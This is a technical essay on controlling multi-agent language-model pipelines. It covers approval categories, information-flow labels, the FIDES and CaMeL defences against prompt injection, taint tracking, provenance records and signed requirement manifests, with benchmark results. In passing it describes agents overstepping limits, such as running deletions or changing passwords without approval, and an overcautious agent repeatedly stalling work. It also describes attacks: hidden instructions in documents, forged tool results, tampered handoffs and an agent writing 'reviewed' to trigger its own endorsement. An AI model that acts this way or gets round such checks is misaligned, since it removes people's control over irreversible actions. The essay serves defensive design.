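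Definitions also need version numbers. HL7 (2023) defines a *directive* as a "legally binding instruction" from a patient or a relative, while the 2026 draft omits "legally binding". Software that moved a record from one version to the other could change what the record means without changing its label.

### Partial approval and mixed documents

Suppose the data owner approves of steps 1 to 3 of a plan but not step 4, the deletion. The simplest solution is to create a new plan with only the approved steps and leave the original as a draft. Marking each step "yes" or "no" in a shared document is riskier because steps can depend on one another. For example, an owner who approves "delete old records" but rejects "make a backup first" as too expensive has approved something more dangerous than the original plan.

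FHIR handles such dependencies by grouping requests under a parent. Each part has the intent "option", so nobody may read it as a request in its own right, and all the parts share the parent's status. To suspend or cancel one part alone, software must create a separate request based on both the parent and the relevant option. This is cumbersome, but it stops an agent from treating one step of a plan as approved on its own.

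A mixed document contains parts from different categories, such as an approved script with a note suggesting what to delete next. If the parts have categories *c*₁ to *c*ₖ, a safe rule for the whole document is

P(document) = P(*c*₁) ∩ … ∩ P(*c*ₖ),

so that recipients may use the document only in ways that every part permits. With the company's four categories, one draft paragraph makes the whole document a draft. This will annoy people whose approved script stops working because someone added a comment to the file, so it is usually better to store the parts separately. A2A would allow a middle course, since each part of an artifact has its own metadata and could have its own category.

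### Emergencies

If the live database is about to run out of space at three in the morning, waiting for three approvals could do more harm than acting without them. For foreseeable emergencies, the company can approve the response beforehand. FHIR's *reflex order* works this way, with software generating an extra authorisation from an earlier one and the first results. The data owner and the operations lead could approve a script that moves old log files to other storage whenever the disk is 95% full. The script has already gone through every promotion and only its trigger is automatic, so running it does not count as a skip.

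The table needs an exception for unforeseen emergencies. The company might let the manager on call promote a draft straight to a release if the action is reversible, the permission expires within a few hours and the usual approvers review the action the next day. The exception should not cover permanent deletion, because moving the records elsewhere would free the same space and the lawyer could still object in the morning.

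### Whether a demotion needs approval

Each promotion leaves the earlier record in place, so a demotion doesn't require a new record. The system revokes every record above the chosen level. For instance, to take a release back to a plan, it revokes the release and the commit, which leaves the plan as the highest valid record. The deletion would then need a new review and release before anyone could run it.

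Any agent that notices a problem should usually be able to demote a work product without permission. A mistaken demotion normally wastes some time, while a delay in stopping a faulty script could destroy the data. The company should still notify the approver whose decision the agent has reversed, since an overcautious agent could otherwise stall the same work repeatedly. Revoking a record also doesn't stop a script that is already running, so operations staff need a separate way to halt it and deal with a half-finished deletion.

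Prohibitions, which FHIR marks with the field `doNotPerform`, are the exception. Suppose the lawyer orders the company not to delete the records of any customer with an open dispute. If an agent downgraded this order to a proposal, the change would look like a demotion in the table, but it would allow the deletion to go ahead. The company should therefore judge each change by the uses it newly permits. Weakening a prohibition counts as a promotion of whatever it forbade, and only someone entitled to lift the prohibition should be able to approve the change.

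## Keeping labels attached as text passes through language models

Software can keep a label outside the text, where no agent can reword it, but it still has to label whatever the next agent writes. If a planning agent combines the company's own policy with a guide from an unknown website, the software must label the resulting plan as trusted or untrusted. Since the 1970s, information-flow control has used the rule that a result is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy input. This rule works well for ordinary programs, but with language models it soon marks nearly everything as untrusted.

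### How labels combine

In 1976 Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, described a security policy with three main parts:

- a finite set of labels
- a relation →, where A → B means that information labelled A may flow into something labelled B
- an operation ⊕, the *join*, which gives the label of anything made from A and B together.

The simplest labels for trust are T (trusted) and U (untrusted). Trusted information may flow anywhere, so T → U, but untrusted information may not flow into anything that must stay trusted. It follows that T ⊕ T = T and T ⊕ U = U. A result made from inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ may go to a destination *d* only if

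ℓ(*x*₁) ⊕ … ⊕ ℓ(*x*ₙ) → ℓ(*d*),

where ℓ means "the label of".

Denning showed that, under mild assumptions, such labels form a *lattice*, in which any two labels A and B have a single least restrictive label that covers both, called their join and written A ⊕ B. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) explains that information from A and from B must each be allowed to flow into A ⊕ B, and that any destination that may receive both separately may also receive the combination. Without the first requirement, an agent could get a dubious guide labeled as trusted by pasting in a line of company policy.

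In the records example, suppose the research agent reads a supplier's guide on the web.

| Work product | Made from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Research note | Storage bill (T), supplier's guide (U) | U |
| Plan | Research note (U), company's retention policy (T) | U |
| Script | Plan (U), list of database tables (T) | U |

If the live database accepts only commands labelled T, the release agent can't run the script.

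Information can also influence a result without being copied into it. In Denning's example, `if a = 0 then b := 0`, the value of b can afterwards reveal something about a. This is an *implicit flow*, and the rule adds the condition's label to the result's label. An agent that runs a script because a website recommended it produces the same kind of flow, even if the command contains no words from the website. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' behaviour, concludes that influence can make an agent unsafe even when the content looks harmless.

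Denning was mainly concerned with secrecy. Biba applied similar ideas to integrity, meaning protection against improper changes, in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Under one of Biba's policies, the *low-water mark*, a process *s* that reads an object *o* drops to the integrity level

min(*i*(*s*), *i*(*o*)).

When an agent at level 3 reads a web page at level 1, the agent drops to level 1, and anything it writes afterward is also level 1. This is the same rule as the join, written as a minimum because higher numbers mean more trust.

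According to lecture slides from Purdue University, the low-water mark assumes that a process may pick up bad information from its sources but doesn't introduce any itself. Language models violate this assumption. Some of the summaries Chu studied included restrictions that did not exist, and a program following Biba's rule would label such a summary trusted if all its inputs were trusted.

### Raising a label by endorsement

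The strictest guarantee in this field is *noninterference*. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, define it by comparing two runs of a program. Applied to trust, let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be starting states with the same trusted data but possibly different untrusted data. A program *c* satisfies noninterference if

*M*₁ =ₜ *M*₂ ⟹ *c*(*M*₁) ≈ₜ *c*(*M*₂),

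so that changing the untrusted inputs never changes the trusted results. The company would have to delete the same records whatever the supplier's guide contained. That would be safe, but it would also make the guide useless for deciding what to delete.

Practical systems therefore need *endorsement*, which *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) describes as treating information as more trustworthy than what influenced it. When the data owner reads the plan and accepts its use of the guide, the software can raise the plan's label from U to T. Joins can only preserve or lower trust, so endorsement is the only legitimate way to raise it. An agent doesn't endorse the guide by summarising it or rewriting it in the company's house style.

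### Who may influence an endorsement

The corresponding step for secrecy is *declassification*, the deliberate release of secret information. Zdancewic and Myers introduced *robust declassification*, under which an attacker who interferes with a system learns no more than one who only watches.

Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give a one-line program that fails this test:

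p := u × s

Here p is public, s is secret, and the attacker controls u. When u is zero, p reveals nothing. The attacker can set u to one and read s, even though only the program can release s.

Endorsement has the same weakness. Myers and colleagues reject a program in which the attacker controls whether an endorsement happens. A version for the records example would be:

```python
if plan.reviewed:      # the planning agent fills in this field
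    endorse(plan)
```

The planning agent can't call `endorse`, but it can get the same result by writing "reviewed" in its own plan. The type system that Myers and colleagues propose allows endorsement only at points in a program where untrusted data can't affect whether it happens. The company should therefore read the endorsement decision from a record that only the data owner can write. The planning agent may still write the plan.

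Cecchetti and colleagues add a second condition, *transparent endorsement*, which requires that whoever supplied the information could have read it. They illustrate it with a sealed-bid auction. Neither Alice nor Bob can read the other's bid, but a badly labelled system lets Bob submit "Alice's bid plus one" without seeing the number. If the auctioneer endorses this bid, Bob always wins at the lowest possible price. With labels that list people, the condition is roughly

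writers(*w*) ⊆ readers(*w*).

Bob wrote the bid but can't read Alice's number, so the auctioneer must refuse it.

This problem could arise if a company required a secret code before a release. Suppose the operations lead gives the release agent the code only after checking the backup. A faulty program might copy the stored code into the agent's answer, so the check would pass even though the agent never received the code. *Nonmalleable information flow*, which combines transparent endorsement with robust declassification, would rule this out.

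Kanniwadi and Myers restate the property more simply. A program has it if attackers gain nothing from being able to make their changes to data depend on secrets they can't read. They also prove that, in programs that pass their type checker, it is enough to consider what an attacker could do at the points where labels change. Reviewers could then concentrate on the few lines of code that call `endorse`. The proof covers programs in a small language designed for the purpose, so it doesn't cover the judgement of a language model that such a program calls.

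### Why almost everything becomes untrusted

A compiler can work out that a total depends on only two of a table's three columns. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a language model, because any part of its context might affect any part of its output. Sandhu's account of the traditional rule for a program that nobody has analysed is to assume that everything it reads flows into everything it writes. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), this is currently the only safe assumption for language models, and it leads to a "label explosion" in which the labels no longer distinguish anything. The problem is also called *over-tainting* or *label creep*.

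A small calculation shows how fast it happens. If an agent reads *n* inputs, and each is trusted with probability 0.97 independently of the others, its output keeps a trusted label with probability 0.97ⁿ. For twenty inputs,

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54.

If 3% of inputs are untrusted and each output depends on twenty inputs, 46% of outputs are untrusted. With fifty inputs, only 22% of outputs would keep the trusted label. To keep it on 95% of outputs with twenty inputs, each input would have to be trusted with probability 0.95^(1/20), or about 99.7%.

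If untrusted inputs tend to arrive together rather than independently, for example as several pages from one website, they affect fewer outputs. In the extreme case where each task's inputs are either all trusted or all untrusted, 97% of outputs keep the trusted label. But an agent that reads at least one web page in every task would never produce an output labeled trusted.

Over-tainting can make a system less safe. If the software asks a person to approve every action with an untrusted label, the person sees so many requests that they may stop reading them carefully. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article for developers, gives this as a reason to ask for approval only when it is needed.

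### FIDES: hiding untrusted text from the agent

Researchers at Microsoft built FIDES to reduce over-tainting without guessing which inputs mattered. As Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain, it keeps untrusted text out of the agent's context. In the records example, it would work as follows:

1. The agent receives the data owner's request, so its context has the label T.
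2. It fetches the supplier's guide, which has the label U. FIDES stores the guide in a variable and shows the agent only the variable's name, so the context remains trusted.
3. The agent needs the retention period that the guide recommends. It asks a second language model, which has no tools, to find it. FIDES stores the answer in another variable, also labelled U.
4. The agent requests a deletion and gives that variable as the cut-off. FIDES checks the labels before it runs the tool.

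For a consequential action, the policy requires

ℓ(call) ⊕ ℓ(argument₁) ⊕ … ⊕ ℓ(argumentₙ) = T.

The agent chose the deletion tool in a trusted context, but the cut-off came from the web, so FIDES blocks the call. A company could set a looser policy for messages that requires a trusted recipient but allows untrusted text in the body.

FIDES can also record how much information a value may carry. A policy might accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted document, because an attacker can't fit a set of instructions into one bit. This is a sensible defence against *prompt injection*, in which text hidden in a document takes control of an agent. It is less suitable for protecting approvals, because an approval can itself be a yes-or-no answer to a question such as "Should we delete the old records?"

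Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and a set of prompt-injection attacks. The table gives their results with GPT-4o. The attack counts leave out cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly, and the other columns show the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| System | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
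|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no label checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no label checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks stopped every attack, with or without hidden variables. Under those checks, the variables raised the agent's average task completion across the four settings from 42% to 50%, still far below the 84% for an agent with no protection. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES's advantage over the basic agent with checks doubled to 16 percentage points, mainly because o1 was better at using variables.

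Both models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes with variables. But even better models won't complete every task under the policy, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

Microsoft has since added FIDES's approach to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Developers can turn it on in an agent's configuration and choose whether a call that breaks the policy is blocked or goes to a person for approval. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, also has an experimental version, but it doesn't yet cover every tool.

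### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the data

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, which settles the agent's steps in advance, whereas FIDES lets the agent choose its next step after each result. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes two language models. The first writes a plan for the user's request as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The second extracts values from untrusted documents but can't send instructions to the first.

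An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with *capabilities*, which record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their capabilities, then allows or denies the call. CaMeL thus separates control flow (which steps happen and in what order) from data flow (the values those steps use). The supplier's guide could still change the retention period, which the policy would have to catch, but the guide couldn't add a deletion to a plan that had none.

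A fixed program is less flexible, because it can branch only for situations that the first model foresaw. Costa and colleagues classified a task in AgentDojo as *data dependent* if the right steps depend on what the agent finds along the way. Such tasks made up 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks. These figures suggest that a fixed plan would limit some companies much more than others, though they don't measure CaMeL's failures. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that features of Python such as dynamic typing and exceptions make it hard to prove, before a program runs, that it respects the rules on information flow.

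### Working out which inputs mattered

*Permissive propagation* reduces over-tainting by dropping the labels of inputs that had no effect on the response. Costa and colleagues describe a method from Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies the messages that influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone, so the new version needs only their labels. RTBAS, a research system from 2025, uses either a judge model or the agent's own attention scores to find the earlier messages that matter for the next tool call. It asks the user to confirm a call only when it can't establish that the call is safe.

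Another option is to run the model with and without an input and compare the results. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that repeated runs can make this too slow for agents that need to respond quickly.

All these methods can misclassify an influential input as irrelevant, and the output then gets a trusted label it shouldn't have. The conservative rule avoids this error as long as the labels stay attached. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares FIDES with its own tracker, NeuroTaint, on test scenarios.

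| Type of scenario | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Influence across sessions or agents | Found 28 of 30 | Found 5 of 30 |
| Influence through several rewordings | Found 35 of 42 | Found 31 of 42 |
| No influence | 1 false alarm in 140 | 94 false alarms in 140 |
| No influence, but several sources on the same topic | 14 false alarms in 14 | 9 false alarms in 14 |

FIDES's false alarms are expected under the conservative rule. Its misses are more surprising, and the most likely explanation is that text reached another session or agent without its label. NeuroTaint did much better on both false alarms and misses, but it raised a false alarm every time several sources covered the same topic, as company documents often do. It also missed one in six influences that passed through several rewordings. That error rate might be acceptable for messaging a colleague, but the conservative rule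 is safer for deleting a database.

### Labels across several agents

In a chain, the software that connects the agents has to carry the labels, because a receiving agent has no reliable way to reconstruct them from the text. It may also be unable to see inside some agents, such as those another company runs. A safe label for such an agent's output is

ℓ(output) = ℓ(agent) ⊕ ℓ(*m*₁) ⊕ … ⊕ ℓ(*m*ₖ),

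where *m*₁ to *m*ₖ are all the messages the agent has ever received, since it may remember earlier tasks.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated how labels spread under this kind of rule. The simulation used no language models and treated each agent as a black box that takes on the strictest label it encounters. The labels stood for sensitive data, but an "untrusted" label would spread the same way. Most experiments used random tasks with twenty tool calls, and the researchers measured the share of calls that received the strict label.

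How the agents were connected made a modest difference. With five agents and four sensitive calls, a central coordinator raised the share by about 5 percentage points compared with an ideal network in which agents could contact one another directly when the task required it. A hierarchy raised it by about 4 points and a ring by about 3. In these arrangements, messages pass through agents that don't need them, which then pick up the label and spread it.

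Direct links between all the agents avoided this extra spread, but linking *n* agents this way creates *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links to monitor (10 for five agents, 190 for twenty). Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the spread in every arrangement. For the records company, that would mean one agent that reads the web and does little else. Labels built up even in the ideal network, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to relax them.

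Other work from 2026 adds checks on what passes between agents:

- **SEAgent**, from Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, gives each agent, tool and database a fixed label. It traces the path of calls from one agent to the next and blocks paths that the policy forbids, so it needs no access to an agent's internals. It stopped every attack in its benchmarks. However, it assumes that agents exceed their authority only when hostile input prompts them to, which excludes cases like the records example.
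- *SafeFlow* (2026) carries labels along each link in a workflow and holds back irreversible actions until it has checked the workflow as a whole. Language models perform some of its stages, so the result can vary between runs.
- *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) registers each summary as a new record that inherits the labels of all its sources. A separate model then compares any outgoing message with those sources, which helps it notice a paraphrased secret.

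### Why a trusted draft is still a draft

Suppose the research agent had used only the storage bill, the retention policy and the database, and not the supplier's guide. Every input would be trusted, and so would the note, the plan and the script. The deletion would pass FIDES's check for consequential actions even though neither the lawyer nor the data owner had approved it.

The labels in this case would be correct, because no outsider influenced the text. But integrity labels record who could have influenced a work product, not what others may use it for. For example, Microsoft's article describes a labelling scheme for GitHub that marks everything from a private repository as trusted. Under that scheme, the company's unapproved drafts would count as trusted as soon as an agent saved them in a private repository.

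Costa and colleagues saw a mild version of this in one of their banking tasks, where the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a payment suspicious from its amount, without reading the description, and changed the password. The policy allowed the change because every value the agent had used was trusted. The researchers also note that language models can misread a user's intentions even when no data is hostile.

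The category therefore needs a label of its own. With *c*(*w*) as the category of work product *w*, the software should allow a use *r* only if

ℓ(*w*) → ℓ(*r*) and *r* ∈ P(*c*(*w*)),

where ℓ(*r*) is the level of trust that the use requires. The first condition keeps out untrusted influence, and the second requires a category that permits the use.

Categories also need a different rule for combining than trust labels do. A summary of two trusted documents is trusted, but merging two approved plans doesn't produce an approved plan, because their steps may conflict and nobody has reviewed the combination. Whatever a language model writes should therefore start as a draft, even if the model only reworded an approved text.

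Restrictions should pass to the new text automatically, much as limits on readers do. In an example from Microsoft, an agent drafts a reply using one email that Alex and Priya may read and another that Alex and Marco may read. Only Alex may read the result:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

Likewise, if the lawyer forbids deleting the records of customers with open disputes, that ban should apply to every plan and script based on the lawyer's note.

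A lattice can't express the permitted promotions either. Its flow relation is *transitive*, so if information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow directly from A to C. The records company, however, lets a draft reach release one step at a time but never directly. Sandhu discusses a similar case, in which secret information may become public only after a sanitising process. He notes that systems usually treat such rules as exceptions outside the lattice. The company should therefore store its table of promotions separately from its trust labels.

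It should also keep endorsements separate from promotions. A security analyst might confirm that the supplier's guide is genuine and raise the research note from U to T. The note would then be a trusted draft, but the data owner would still have to decide whether to make it a plan.

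## Recording where work came from and signing what is handed over

A label gives a work product's category but not the reasons for it. If the operations lead at the records company finds a deletion script labelled "release", they may need to know which plan it came from, which agent wrote it and who approved each promotion. A provenance record can hold this information, and a digital signature lets anyone detect later changes to it. Software companies already use both to protect the programs they publish. But when a language model writes the text being signed, the signature also protects any mistakes in it, such as a requirement the model got wrong.

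### What a provenance record should contain

The record for the deletion plan might look like this:

```json
{
  "product":   "sha256:7c1e...",
  "category":  "plan",
  "step":      "promote draft to plan",
  "made_by":   "planning-agent, version 14",
  "on_behalf": "data owner",
  "inputs":    ["sha256:a90b...", "sha256:33f2..."],
  "approval":  "sha256:e518..."
}
```

Each code is a content hash, shortened here. The two inputs are the research note and the company's retention policy, and the approval is the data owner's stored decision.

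As in an approval record, the hashes identify exact versions, so the company can tell next year which retention policy the planning agent read. The agent's version number should cover its model, instructions and tools, since a change to any of them can change its output. Because the category and the approval are in the same record, software can find a plan that has no approval without analyzing the plan's text.

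The program that runs the agents should write this record, not the agents. An agent that lists its own inputs can leave one out or cite the wrong ones, as a memory writer did in the experiments described earlier. The program can log everything that entered the agent's context. Some of those inputs won't have influenced the plan, but listing them does little harm because a provenance record doesn't block anything by itself.

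### The records example as a graph

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published PROV, a general model for describing where things came from. Its three basic elements are entities, activities and agents. An *entity* is a thing with a history, such as a file. An *activity* happens over a period and uses or produces entities. An *agent* is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears responsibility for an activity, so the data owner and the planning agent are both agents in PROV's sense.

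If the records company had followed its own rules, the first promotion would look like this in PROV's terms:

```text
proposed steps   wasGeneratedBy      planning
planning         used                research note, retention policy
planning         wasAssociatedWith   planning agent
planning agent   actedOnBehalfOf     data owner

approval         wasGeneratedBy      owner's review
owner's review   used                proposed steps, lawyer's clearance
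owner's review   wasAssociatedWith   data owner

plan             wasDerivedFrom      proposed steps
plan             wasGeneratedBy      promotion
promotion        used                proposed steps, approval
```

The script, the commit and the release would extend the graph in the same way. The relations point back in time, like FHIR's `basedOn` links.

In the original run, nobody approved anything, so the graph would contain no owner's review or approval. It would still have an unbroken line from the note through the plan and the script to the deletion, so an unbroken history doesn't show that anyone gave permission. Neither does the relation `actedOnBehalfOf`, since the planning agent works for the data owner whether or not the owner has seen its plan. PROV has no built-in field for a work product's category, so the company would have to add one, which the standard allows.

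*PROV-AGENT* (2025), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, extends PROV to the prompts, responses and decisions of AI agents to help trace errors that spread when one agent's output becomes another's input. An open-source system captures the records in near real time, and the researchers evaluated it on scientific workflows that ran across small local devices, cloud services and supercomputers. With such records, the company could see how a condition disappeared, but it would need an approval record to know whether anyone had agreed to drop it.

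Companies also need provenance for ordinary questions. Eon's engineers call "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week" a weak answer to share because a colleague can't check it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's account of Eon's assistant. The right answer can also depend on who asked, since Eon's customers may define "active customer" differently by team and region. A2A has no standard field for the person asking, so Eon writes the user's identity into the conversation's identifier. This works because Eon controls the software at both ends, but another company's agent might not know how to read the identity from the identifier.

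### What hashes and signatures prove

Finding two files with the same SHA-256 hash would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts with known methods, so in practice two files with equal hashes are identical. But anyone can calculate a hash, so if the coding agent can replace both the script and the stored hash, it can make them match.

A *digital signature* prevents this with a pair of keys. The signer combines the file with a private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if the file has changed by even one character or if someone signed it with a different key. Software usually puts structured data into a standard form before signing it, because the same fields in a different order would otherwise produce a different signature.

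An agent's private key should stay out of the model's context, because a hostile document might cause the model to reveal it. Instead, the program that runs the model holds the key and signs for the agent. A valid signature on a plan then proves that the planning agent's software sent that exact text, but not that the plan is good.

Signatures also stay valid after circumstances change. Someone could reuse last month's signed approval for this month's task unless the approval names the task and has an expiry date. If the data owner withdraws an approval, its signature remains valid, so the company also has to check the approval's current status before acting.

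### Checking the order of steps with in-toto and SLSA

Signing each file separately does not show whether the right people handled it in the right order. in-toto, an open-source framework for protecting software production, checks this with two kinds of signed document. The project's owner signs a *layout*, which lists the steps, the keys that may sign for each one, and the files each step should use and produce. Whoever performs a step signs a *link*, which lists the hashes of the *materials* that went in and the *products* that came out.

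A simplified layout for the deletion might contain these steps:

| Step | Permitted signer | Materials | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Planning agent's software | Research note, retention policy | Proposed steps |
| Approve plan | Data owner | Proposed steps, lawyer's clearance | Plan |
| Write script | Coding agent's software | Plan | Script, settings |
| Review | Reviewer | Plan, script, settings, test results | Commit |
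| Approve release | Operations lead | Commit, backup test, current legal clearance | Release |

Before the deletion runs, a program checks every signature and compares the materials of each step with the products of earlier ones. The check fails if the planning agent sends its proposal straight to the coding agent, because the data owner's link is missing. It also fails if the coding agent edits the script after the review, because the hash no longer matches the one the reviewer signed.

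in-toto compares files by hash, so it can't detect a change of meaning within a permitted step. The planning agent's proposal is a different file from the research note, and its hash will differ whether or not the proposal kept the words "pending legal review". For conventional software, a second party can sometimes repeat a build and confirm that the result is identical. Repeating the planning step is less informative, because a language model may word the plan differently each time even when it makes no mistake.

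SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of security levels for software production. According to SLSA's *Tracks*, the build track covers which entity built a package, by what process and from what inputs. The lowest level requires only a record of this information, called provenance, and higher levels add protection against tampering. The current version, 1.2, added a track for source code, which covers threats from writing, reviewing and managing code (SLSA, 2025). Level 2 of that track covers history and provenance, level 3 covers continuous enforcement of technical controls, and level 4 adds review by a second trusted person.

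The source track could help the records company prove that someone reviewed the script before it became a commit. Build provenance could prove which version of the code the running program was built from. Neither covers the research note, the plan or permission to delete customer data. The company would need its own records for those, though it could use in-toto's general format for signed statements, as SLSA's provenance does.

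### An experiment with signed requirements

A company could also sign each of the user's requirements and check the final decision against them. Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), using invented requests for computer access, financial approval and the approval of new suppliers. Each request had three settings to decide, two mandatory requirements, some preferences and several irrelevant sentences. It also included a rule from a withdrawn draft, which the agents were supposed to ignore.

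The pipeline worked as follows:

1. An *orchestrator*, the only agent that saw the user's request, wrote a handoff.
2. A relay delivered the handoff to two *workers* and a *merger*.
3. Each worker proposed values for its own settings.
4. The merger combined the proposals into a final decision.
5. In some versions, a check could reject the decision. The merger then had one chance to repair it, and if it failed again, the system did nothing.

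One requirement in each request depended on settings from both workers, so neither could satisfy it alone. For example, one worker decided whether a security review was needed, the other decided whether a supplier got remote access, and the requirement prohibited certain combinations of the two.

Chen and colleagues compared three main forms of handoff: a free-text summary, structured JSON with a separate entry for each requirement, and a signed *manifest*. In the manifest, each requirement had an exact quotation from the request and a logical condition that code could test. Ordinary code dropped any item whose quotation wasn't in the request, signed the rest, and later tested the final decision against every condition. The researchers also tried an unsigned manifest, and a structured handoff with a language model as the checker.

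In an *unsafe commit*, the system carried out a decision that broke one of the user's requirements. The table gives the percentage of runs with an unsafe commit for the small model Qwen3-8B. Each cell covers 48 runs.

| Condition | Free text | Structured | Structured, model checker | Unsigned manifest | Signed manifest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 62.5 | 56.2 | 18.8 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Relay shortens the handoff | 75.0 | 56.2 | 16.7 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
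| Relay alters a requirement | 91.7 | 91.7 | 52.1 | 79.2 | 0.0 |
| False tool result misleads a worker | 75.0 | 64.6 | 16.7 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| False tool result misleads the merger | 60.4 | 52.1 | 18.8 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Across the three attacks, unsafe commits fell from 69.4% with structured handoffs to 9.0% with signed manifests. About half of this reduction came from the attack that altered requirements, where the result was certain because any change invalidates the signature. In the other two attacks, the unsigned manifest did exactly as well as the signed one. The safety gain in those two came from checking the decision in code, and much of it also appeared without an attack.

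Tampering with the signed manifest also stopped work every time. The system did nothing in 97.9% of the tampered runs and failed for other reasons in the rest, so an attacker who can alter handoffs could still block every task. When the task is deleting data, doing nothing is much better than following a forged instruction, but the company would need a way to resend the original.

### Code and language models as checkers

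The researchers compared the two kinds of checker on the same decisions. In the runs where false tool results misled an agent, the merger's first decision broke a requirement 61 times. The code caught 78.7% of these, and a language model with the same information caught 59.0%. On 28 correct decisions from runs without those attacks, the model's false-alarm rate was 42.9 percentage points higher than the code's. The code ran in microseconds. Using the model as the deciding checker raised token use to about 1.5 times that of a plain structured handoff, compared with 1.25 times for signed manifests. A better model or prompt might narrow the gap.

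Code that applies logical conditions exactly still missed about a fifth of the violations because some conditions were wrong or missing. The orchestrator had correctly extracted the main requirement in only 80.9% of manifests. It had also marked 54 of 139 extracted items as mandatory when the user had stated them as preferences. This change happened at the first handoff, and the signature then covered the incorrect labels.

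Chen and colleagues measured how much this mattered by replacing the orchestrator's manifests with correct ones. Unsafe commits fell to zero in every condition. Without an attack, the share of tasks the system completed correctly rose from 43.8% to 60.4%.

### When signing did not help

Qwen3-8B made many mistakes even without an attack, so the checks had many to catch. Two other models were much more reliable with ordinary structured handoffs. The table shows results for runs without an attack, first with structured handoffs and then with signed manifests.

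| Model | Unsafe commits | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.2% → 14.6% | 43.8% → 43.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.8% → 11.1% | 97.2% → 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 8.3% → 16.7% | 91.7% → 77.8% |

Each model's increase in unsafe commits was three extra cases out of 36, which could be due to chance. The probable cause is that the manifest sometimes contained a badly extracted condition, which the code then enforced. With a plain handoff, these models usually made the right decision. gpt-oss-20b also failed to produce a usable manifest in 22% of tasks, partly because of formatting problems.

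All three models still needed protection against tampering. When the relay altered a requirement, structured handoffs led to unsafe commits in 83.3% of runs with gpt-oss-20b and 100% with gemma-4-12b, while signed manifests led to none. A company whose agents rarely lose requirements would therefore gain little from a signed manifest unless someone might interfere with its handoffs. The researchers didn't test any leading model, and a small test of GPT-5.6-luna, a cheap OpenAI model, followed the same pattern.

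### Errors made before signing

Chen and colleagues then attacked the orchestrator instead of the handoff, by adding one misleading line to the text it read before writing the manifest. Requiring exact quotations didn't prevent this, because the false line was now part of that text. Under this attack, unsafe commits with signed manifests rose sharply for every model. In every case the signature was valid, but the manifest was already wrong when the software signed it.

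The same thing can happen without an attacker, as the earlier experiments on summaries suggest. Suppose the lawyer writes "Do not delete the records of customers with open disputes", and the orchestrator extracts "Avoid deleting the records of customers with open disputes where practical". Once signed, the weaker version will pass unchanged through any number of handoffs to the release agent. The signature may make the error harder to notice, since people tend to trust a document that has passed a security check.

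As a remedy, the researchers propose a *gate*, a set of checks in ordinary code between extraction and signing. The most useful check finds sentences in the request that contain words such as "must" or "never" and blocks signing unless a valid item in the manifest covers each one. The researchers tested the gate on the recorded runs. The first three columns give the percentage of runs with an unsafe commit.

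| Model | No attack, no gate | Attack before signing, no gate | Same attack, with gate | Ordinary requests the gate refused | Change in tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 45.8% | −8.3 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1 | 63.9 | 0.0 | 11.1% | −2.8 points |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7 | 97.2 | 0.0 | 22.2% | No change |

The gate blocked less successful work than its refusal rates suggest. Of the 22 ordinary requests it refused with Qwen3-8B, seven would have led to unsafe commits, eleven had already failed or stopped for another reason, and four would have succeeded. With gemma-4-12b, none of the eight refused requests would have succeeded.

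The zeros in the table are a best case. The attacks used three fixed templates, and the researchers took some of the gate's word lists from those templates, so an attack worded differently might get through. Real requirements are also less regular. "No deletions before legal signs off" contains neither "must" nor "never", and a rule such as "keep anything we might need in court" is hard to turn into a condition code can test.

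For the deletion, the company could reduce the risk by taking requirements only from authenticated sources, such as the lawyer's own account, and by showing the lawyer the extracted version beside the original words to confirm. Chen and colleagues recommend this kind of confirmation for irreversible actions but did not test it.

### What A2A signs

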